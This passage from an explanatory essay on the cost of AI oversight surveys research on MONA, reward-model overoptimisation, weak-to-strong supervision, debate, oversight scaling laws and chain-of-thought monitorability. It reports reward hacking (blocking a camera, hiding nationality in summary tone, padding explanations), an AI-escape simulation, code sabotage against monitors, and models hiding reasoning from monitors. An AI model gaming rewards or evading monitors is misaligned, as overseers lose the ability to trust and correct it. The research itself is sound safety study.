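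The task was also easy for MONA. MONA doesn't reward the agent for putting facts it will need later into its summary. This did no harm because each application had only five to ten relevant facts and the summary could be any length, so the agent could repeat them all. Lindner expects performance would have dropped with long applications and short summaries. He would then have the overseer also rate whether each summary contained the relevant information, which would recover some of the loss but require more oversight.

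A reader of the companion post asked whether the developer might do just as well by letting the overseer choose the actions. The reply was that the MONA agent's true score rose during training. On the loan task, the monitor was an untrained copy of the same model, so the trained agent was better than its overseer would have been. But the agent also learned from the correct loan decisions in the data, which an overseer's approval alone would not have provided.

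### Foresight and planning horizon

Instead of language models, the third experiment uses an agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid, usually four squares by four. The developer wants one box in the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

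To simulate an overseer, the researchers trained a well-behaved policy that puts in only one box. The approval for an action was the expected future reward if this policy took over afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the well-behaved policy wouldn't then push in a second box. The researchers varied the agent's *planning horizon*, the number of steps over which it optimises its reward, from one step (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training).

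With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the developer wanted. As the planning horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from all of them. When random errors were added to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, and they needed to plan further ahead to make up for the poor guidance. But at some horizons, which Lindner recalled as roughly five to fifteen steps, the agent still did the task without blocking the camera. He said the errors did much less harm than he had expected.

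A better overseer and a longer planning horizon can therefore partly substitute for each other. A developer with a poor overseer can let the agent plan further ahead, as long as the horizon is too short for the shortest hack. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. In practice, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so a cautious developer would choose a shorter horizon than necessary and lose some performance.

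A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, even without hacking. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain why they can't prove that the tax shrinks steadily as the horizon grows.

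Random errors are also a milder test than a human overseer's mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern that an agent can learn. Lindner agreed that consistent errors could be a bigger problem, especially if the overseer happens to favour actions that set up a hack.

### Why the training reward can give the tax the wrong sign

The difference in training reward between an ordinary agent and a bounded one is the difference in how well they do what the developer wants, plus the difference in how far the reward overstates their performance. In the camera task, leaving aside a small penalty for each step, the ordinary agent earns 2 and the bounded MONA agent earns 1, so bounding the agent seems to halve its performance. The researchers also recorded a true score, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. The ordinary agent's true score is 0, and the MONA agent's is 1.

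In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer. They didn't use MONA. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and rewarded it for the reasons it gave. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so extra facts never lowered the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where only three mattered.

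| Reward used in training | Score on that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 0.731 |
| Flawed | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The stricter overseer raised the true score by 0.204 points, but a developer who compared each model on its own reward would conclude that it had lowered performance by 0.069. The flawed reward also did harm in all ten replication runs, although the amount varied widely. MONA would not have prevented this harm, because padding an explanation takes only one step.

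The kind of error in the overseer's ratings also mattered. Rewards that mostly ranked explanations in the right order did no harm, even when the scores were inaccurate. A reward that checked only the final decision did almost nothing to improve the explanations, because nearly every answer soon received the maximum score and the model had nothing left to learn from. An overseer who wants an agent to have good reasons may therefore get a better agent by rating those reasons, whatever the effect on the reported reward.

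These results don't show that the true tax is usually negative, because Farquhar and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which ordinary training would hack the reward, leaving MONA something to fix. On a task with a reliable reward, the gap in training reward would be a real loss, but their experiments include no such task. They also tried an auction game, where they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents never settled on collusion, and both methods led to the same honest bidding. The researchers suspected that ordinary training had not worked well enough, so the matching results may not show that the tax was zero.

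Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations. When the project began, language models were too weak at multi-step tasks for reinforcement learning of either kind to improve them. He expected such tests to be much easier by 2025.

The experiments also don't account for the resources needed to produce approval ratings, because both methods received the same ratings. Filan suggested that MONA might save compute, since training doesn't have to pass rewards back through many steps. Lindner thought that producing good approval would probably use more resources than this saved. But he had also seen some MONA agents learn from fewer attempts, because early approval steered them towards promising first steps. Nobody has totalled these effects, so it is unknown how much extra compute MONA needs overall, if any.

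### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to recover lost performance is to let the overseer see what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and they based approval of the summary on whether that decision was correct. The agent still optimised only one step, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. The frozen model reacted to the tone without being trained to, so the agent received approval for exploiting this.

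The paper ranks possible overseers from most to least cautious. The first two judge an action by whether they can see why it helps, and the experiments above mostly used the second. Each later overseer relies more on the action's result.

| How the overseer rates an action | What the developer risks |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Losing plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
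| Predicts its value if the agent carries on | Losing plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Approving a hack because the predictor foresees a high reward |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the reward | Letting the agent nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewarding any hack that works in the simulator |
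| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Ordinary reinforcement learning, with all its hacks |

Christiano raised the same difficulty about approving an action because it worked. Moving down the table should raise the measured reward and may recover moves like move 37, but it lets the agent earn reward from results that nobody can explain. Filan observed that approval is safe if the overseer has no idea that an action will lead to a good result, or if she sees that it will do so by bad means. The problem arises when she can predict the good result but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this combination was uncommon, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

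### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The researchers built the overseer in the camera experiment from a correct solution, but a real developer would have to train one from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a first attempt at this on the same grid. One model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two.

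| Training | Hacks the reward | Does what the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer scored 88 percentage points lower than the one with the exact overseer, but it also had far less training, so the gap can't be attributed to the change of overseer alone. The first two rows come from DeepMind's released data, from runs of about a million training steps. The agent with the learned overseer trained for 1,536 steps, roughly 650 times fewer. Nearly any agent would do badly after so few steps, and Heath attributes the result to too little training. With a million steps, the agent might have reached 99.9%, levelled off well below that, or started to block the camera.

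The absence of hacking is just as hard to interpret, because blocking the camera and then moving two boxes takes more skill than moving one, and an agent that rarely manages one box has little chance to discover this hack. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most settings had only one run. The 11.9% is the best result among several settings, so luck may have raised it. The overseer also had the advantage of learning from examples of hacking, which a developer who can't detect hacks wouldn't have.

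Separating the effect of the overseer from that of the short training would require training agents with exact and learned approval on the same setup, for the same number of steps, until both stopped improving. This would show whether agents trained with the learned overseer need more compute to reach the same capability or can't reach it at all.

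## Experiments that vary the overseer's size, ability and budget

The MONA experiments gave the agent either a good overseer or a poor one, but did not measure what a developer would have to spend to turn a poor overseer into a good one. Other researchers have varied the overseer's size, training data, thinking time and general ability. Most of them made the overseer weaker than the agent, to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their results therefore give only indirect evidence of what the oversight margin costs, by showing how much goes wrong when the margin is small or negative and how quickly extra resources help.

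### How far a reward model can take an agent

Developers usually train a reward model to predict the overseer's ratings, then reward the agent for answers this model scores highly, even when the scores are wrong. Measuring the damage with human overseers would take an enormous number of ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which supplied 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers used these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter agent against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

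The gold score rises at first and later falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the distance that optimisation has moved the agent from its original behaviour. (Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) In *best-of-n sampling*, the agent writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score is then

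R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

In best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 answers to each question. Sampling more than that lowers the gold model's score for the chosen answer, so 1.25 is a capability ceiling with this proxy. A better proxy with β = 0.1 gives 1.88 for the same 1,400 answers. Its peak is 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. The better proxy turns the ceiling into an overhead, because sampling more answers now improves the result, though nobody could sample enough to reach the peak.

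In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size that the researchers could predict the peaks. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by being harder to exploit. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

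Gao and colleagues also found that a larger agent did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter agent, 500 times the size of its proxy, reached its best gold score at almost the same d as the 1.2-billion-parameter agent. But they compared only these two sizes, and they think their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the pattern may not hold once agents can.

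The formula also gives a rough value for a moving bound. Suppose the developer collects fresh ratings and trains a new reward model at each of k stages in the run. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one reward model yields a score of 5.4 and four successive ones yield 8.2, so four times the ratings raise the score by about half. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point as k grows.

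The peak also appears without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the agent directly on comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the gain can't grow faster than the square root of log M, whatever method turns the comparisons into a reward. Their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. A gain proportional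 to log M fits almost as well, and doubling it would require only a million. Either way, a developer who already has many comparisons gets very little from more of the same kind. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so they did not test an agent that changes as it trains.

### Overseers larger than the agent

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) come closest to directly testing the oversight margin. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, then used these judges to train story-writing agents with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes from Reddit, compared the agents' stories and gave each agent an Elo rating.

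| Agent (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Elo (average of the run's five best points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1513 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 |

Increasing the judge's size kept helping even after the judge was larger than the agent. The last two rows also suggest that a larger judge can make up for a smaller agent, since a small agent with a large judge did about as well as an agent twice its size with a small judge. Across all the runs with judges of this type, doubling the agent's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. On those figures, a developer who halves the agent's size can make up the loss with a judge about 2.5 times as large. The larger judge adds only to the cost of training, while the smaller agent reduces the cost of each use. Keeping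 the agent much smaller than its judge could therefore be cheaper overall if the agent is used heavily.

That conclusion depends on the gold model, which may be unreliable. When the agent and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the run's highest-rated point opened with the same line. Readers would presumably not want this, so the agent may have been exploiting the gold model's biases as well as the judge's. The exchange rate is also based on a handful of runs from one family of models.

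The judges in the table gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, these thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better agent in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo at the peak. An unfinished version of one thinking judge, which was right 79.2% of the time, also trained a better agent than the finished version, which was right 82.3%.

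The thinking may not have caused the harm. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the gold model also answers immediately, so it may share quirks with the judges that do. When they asked a different, larger model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from agents trained under quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. But accuracy on a fixed test could clearly mislead a developer who uses it to measure the oversight margin, because the agent's stories soon stop resembling the test.

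Agent size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under a thinking judge with 4 billion parameters, larger agents gained more but peaked sooner. The agent with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and the one with 4 billion at around step 320, while the two smallest agents were still near their best at the end of training.

### Many cheap ratings or a few good ones

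*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* called for research on the trade-off between the number and quality of ratings, and on how it changes with model size. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off using yes-or-no questions. A correct label cost 1 unit, and a label from a small, error-prone model cost 0.1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

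| Budget (in correct labels) | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | All |
| 65 | 70% | All |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | None |

On a very small budget, it works best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen correct ones don't teach the model the task. Buying only correct labels works best on a large budget, and a mixture works best in between. At a budget of 257, the best mixture is nine cheap labels for every correct one, which splits the money about evenly between the two kinds. Adding two worked examples to each question improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at no extra cost, probably because the examples brought out knowledge already in the model.

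Raising the budget from 257 to 4,097 units added ten percentage points, or about 2.5 for each doubling. Larger models needed far fewer labels. On a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they brought out most of the knowledge of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten labels, although its earlier training may have prepared it for this kind of test.

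Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. If it holds up, it supports giving capable agents fewer but more careful ratings. But the models already had the relevant knowledge and only had to learn to report it. An agent that has to discover something new, such as a faster way to write the software company's program, may need many more ratings.

### Overseers weaker than the agent

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deliberately put the overseer far below the agent. A small language model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A much stronger model trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trains on correct answers, which shows what it could have done with a perfect overseer. The *performance gap recovered* is

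PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak overseer's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy with correct answers, and S is its accuracy with the weak overseer's labels. If W is 60%, C is 90% and S is 75%, then PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

The strong model consistently did better than its overseer, but the margin depended on the task. On standard language tests, GPT-4 with an overseer at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the best method was to have the weak model label examples for a slightly stronger one, which then labelled examples for the next. Results were worst on predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer. Reward models do this job, so it is the task where a developer would most want a weak overseer to be enough.

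In the invented example, a developer who allows no agent stronger than its overseer gets the weak model's 60%, while one who trains the strong model on weak labels gets 75%. The restriction therefore loses the first developer 15 points, provided the stronger agent would have been safe to use. Neither developer can gain the other 15 points, up to 90%, without a better overseer. A high PGR means that an overseer can get good work out of an agent more capable than itself, so the restriction gives up more performance.

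Burns and colleagues point out that their set-up may be too easy in two ways. The strong models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak supervision only had to bring out an ability the models already had. That training also probably taught them little about what a small model's mistakes look like. A future agent will be able to predict human mistakes very well, and might learn to reproduce them instead of giving a correct answer it could have given.

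Later work looks at when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's errors that depend heavily on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also finds that too much training makes the strong model copy its overseer's mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph problems. Some models reached the maximum reward quickly by producing right answers with reasoning that didn't support them, and these models did poorly on new problems. Training on worked-out reasoning beforehand fixed this, but training on the same questions without the reasoning did not. The extra training that the agent needs beforehand may therefore be part of the cost of a weak overseer.

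### Debate before a weaker judge

In theory, a debate lets a judge check answers far beyond its own ability. Experiments with language models have given mixed results, which seem to depend largely on what the judge can see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges who had not seen the text under discussion. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found little or no benefit on tasks where the judge could see everything. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from giving the judge evidence it lacked, rather than from making it better at judging.

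*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the harder case, in which nothing is hidden. One copy of a strong model answers a coding or logic problem, and a second copy agrees or disagrees with the answer. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The table compares this with a version in which only the first copy argues for its answer. The judge's score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

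| Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

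Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The size of the gap between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For a bounded agent, this gives the developer more protection without losing more good work. It also takes little debate, since one critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing. But these experiments only scored the judges and didn't train any models on their verdicts.

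Debate can also make a judge worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two advisers resolve their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% and lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. A developer who upgrades the overseer may therefore also have to change the oversight method, and a comparison that uses one method throughout could understate the benefit of a stronger overseer.

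### How wide a margin reliable oversight needs

None of these studies says how far above the agent an overseer has to be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide a way to calculate it. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an agent that tries to defeat it. Language models played both parts in four games: a debate, a social game in which one player has a secret role, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a simulation of an AI system trying to escape human control. In each game, every model has one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an agent. If these task ratings are G for the overseer and H for the agent, the overseer wins with probability

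p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then related these task ratings to general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They propose a curve with three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its task rating rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Programs that models wrote for a simple counting game followed this pattern, while the oversight games mostly showed the rising part.

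The slopes of the lines differed between games. In the debate and the escape simulation, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better as agents. In the social game they improved in both roles, and faster as overseers. In the code game they improved faster as agents, which makes it harder for a developer to keep the overseer ahead. They did so because they more often produced a flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

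### Oversight in several steps

When an agent is far more capable than its overseer, a developer could bridge the gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller makes each one safer but requires more of them.

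For example, suppose a model is rated 400 points higher as an overseer than as an agent, and both ratings rise one for one with general ability. If it oversees an agent 400 points above it in general ability, it has a 50% chance of success in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56%, so two steps are best. Without the 400-point advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

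Engels and colleagues estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 general points with the best number of steps, which is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The other three games have estimates between 9.4% and 13.5%, and all four estimates fall as the gap widens. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although one failure could make others more or less likely. The models were playing assigned roles, and an agent trained to resist oversight might behave differently.

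Letting each generation of AI check the next relies on keeping the capability gap between them small. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a reason the plan might fail even if the gap stays small. Some research has no clear test of success, and human judgement of it is wrong in systematic ways. An agent that learns from human approval of such work will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so an overseer built from a hundred copies may have a much smaller advantage over the agent than its computing power suggests.

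### Running the calculation backwards

For a bounded agent, the useful question is how large a lead the overseer needs for a given success rate. Rearranging the Elo formula gives

G − H = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

To succeed 90% of the time, the overseer needs a task rating 382 points above the agent's, and to succeed 99% of the time it needs a lead of 798 points. Each further tenfold cut in failures takes about another 400 points. The lead in general ability needed to get these task ratings depends on the slopes of the lines that relate task rating to general ability. In the table, both lines have the same slope, and the overseer and agent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal.

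| Success rate | Lead on the task | General lead, slope 0.5 | General lead, slope 1 | General lead, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 382 | 763 | 382 | 191 |
| 99% | 798 | 1,597 | 798 | 399 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 600 |

These margins are wide compared with the spread of models in the study. The models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to a version of GPT-4o, yet only 274 general points separated the weakest from the strongest. With a slope of 1, the strongest would succeed against the weakest 83% of the time. The overseer needs a smaller lead in a game that favours it, such as the code game, where even the strongest agents won only about half the time against the weakest overseers.

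If the slopes differ, the required lead changes as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's task rating rises by 1 point for every general point and the overseer's by only 0.5. For every 100 general points the agent gains, the overseer must gain 200, so the lead has to grow by 100. If the overseer's curve has levelled off, no lead in general ability is enough, and the developer has to stop improving the agent. This capability ceiling applies even if money is unlimited. When the overseer's slope is steeper, as in three of the four games, the required lead shrinks and oversight gets easier over time.

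How often the agent gets a chance to cause serious harm also matters. An overseer that succeeds 99% of the time has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 independent attempts. For an even chance of no failures in 1,000 attempts, an overseer needs a lead of about 1,260 points on the task.

Nobody has worked out how much compute such a lead takes for realistic oversight. In Hex, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. At that rate, a lead of 382 points takes about six times the opponent's compute, and a lead of 798 takes about 40 times. If oversight worked like Hex, a company that used its best model as the overseer could train its agent with at most about a sixth of that model's compute for 90% reliability, or a fortieth for 99%.

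### Whether the budget has to grow with the agent

A cost that is small for today's agents might become a large share of the budget for bigger ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes using an exponent to measure this growth. If the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows as N^a, where N is the model's size, then effort grows more slowly than the model when a is below 1. Canale searched for studies that measure this effort directly and found none.

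In Canale's analysis of published data on text classifiers, the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute. In experiments on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting expressed risky attitudes. For flattery it was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several such terms, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so results from small models understate the effort that large ones will need. None of these experiments involved a moving bound.

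## Alignment taxes measured in language models

A developer can also leave the overseer as it is and choose an agent that is easier to oversee. Many current models make this possible because they write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. For example, a coding agent's change to a logging system may look harmless by itself, while the agent's chain of thought shows that it made the change to hide its faults.

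OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimates what a developer gives up by choosing an agent whose reasoning reveals more, and calls this a *monitorability tax*. This is one of the closest measurements to the tax on a bounded agent, because the developer trades the agent's performance against how much the overseer can learn about it.

### Scoring what a monitor can detect

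A monitor is usually another language model that reads what the agent writes and does. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability therefore depends on both how capable the monitor is and how hard the agent is to interpret.

The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, they change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and the monitor must identify which one the agent used. The rest concern a property the researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

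The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. If one case in a hundred is bad, a monitor that clears everything is right 99% of the time but scores 0. A monitor that flags cases at random can't score more than 0.25.

Some evaluations change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and compare its answers. An agent may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a chance difference can look like an effect of the hint. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, along with a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to these chance differences.

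Monitors that read an agent's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. There were exceptions, including very low monitorability on one test of whether an agent's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

To compare agents of different sizes, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of a hundred, then trained them all by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured capability by the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and competitive programming problems. They then compared the monitorability of different models at the same pass rate.

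A large model does more computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so it has more opportunity to work things out without writing them down. A smaller model can often reach a similar pass rate by reasoning for longer. In OpenAI's experiments, the smaller model was then easier to monitor.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two different costs. The invented figures below show how they are related. The large model has 100 billion parameters and the small one has 10 billion, so the small model uses a tenth as much compute per token.

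| Choice | Tokens of reasoning | Compute per answer | Pass rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 2,000 | 1 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 6,000 | 3 | 74% | 0.58 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 60,000 | 3 | 71% | 0.70 |

The small model uses three times as much compute as the large model reasoning briefly, for about the same pass rate, which is a compute tax of 200%. But a developer who already planned to use three units of compute per answer would compare the small model with the large one reasoning for longer. The tax is then a pass rate three points lower, with no extra compute. OpenAI describes this second trade in its own models as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

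Including training can change which model uses less computation overall. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and answering takes two per parameter for each token written. If the large model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the small one on 200 billion, the small model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fewer operations to train. It then uses 8 × 10¹⁴ more operations per answer than the large model reasoning briefly, so its total passes the large model's after about 1.5 billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a specialised tool might never reach it. A developer who has already trained the large model saves no training computation by using the small one.

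Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison doesn't include. The small model in the table writes 30 times as many tokens as the large one does when it reasons briefly, so even if it writes each token five times as fast, the answer takes six times as long.

The trade works only where a smaller model can reach the required pass rate. If the developer's largest model needs its full reasoning effort to solve a problem, a smaller one may fail however long it reasons. Requiring the more readable model would then limit capability, most likely on the hardest tasks, where developers most want their best model.

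OpenAI also trained each model only once. The medium-sized model's monitorability was well off the trend, possibly by chance, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so the trade-off could be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Developers can sometimes learn more about an agent's behavior without changing the agent. OpenAI's researchers asked follow-up questions after the agent had answered, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was brief. Most of the benefit came from the agent's reasoning about the follow-up question; monitors that saw only its reply improved less. If a follow-up takes as much compute as the original answer and the company follows up on 5% of answers, total compute rises by 5%. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that developers could limit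 some of the tax to cases an overseer has reason to examine.

Monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. A developer who pays for a more readable agent may therefore be able to use a less expensive overseer.

Still, the smaller model in this comparison is about as capable as the one it replaces, so the overseer's lead in capability doesn't change, and the overseer only gets closer to knowing what the agent knew. A monitor also doesn't have to endorse anything, so the software company could read all of the agent's reasoning, find no bad intentions, and accept a rewrite that nobody there understands.

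### Models that need less written reasoning

The benefit of a smaller model depends on the agent having to write down its reasoning, and newer models have to do so less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining (those with lower *perplexity*) can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

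*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student at most 6 minutes.

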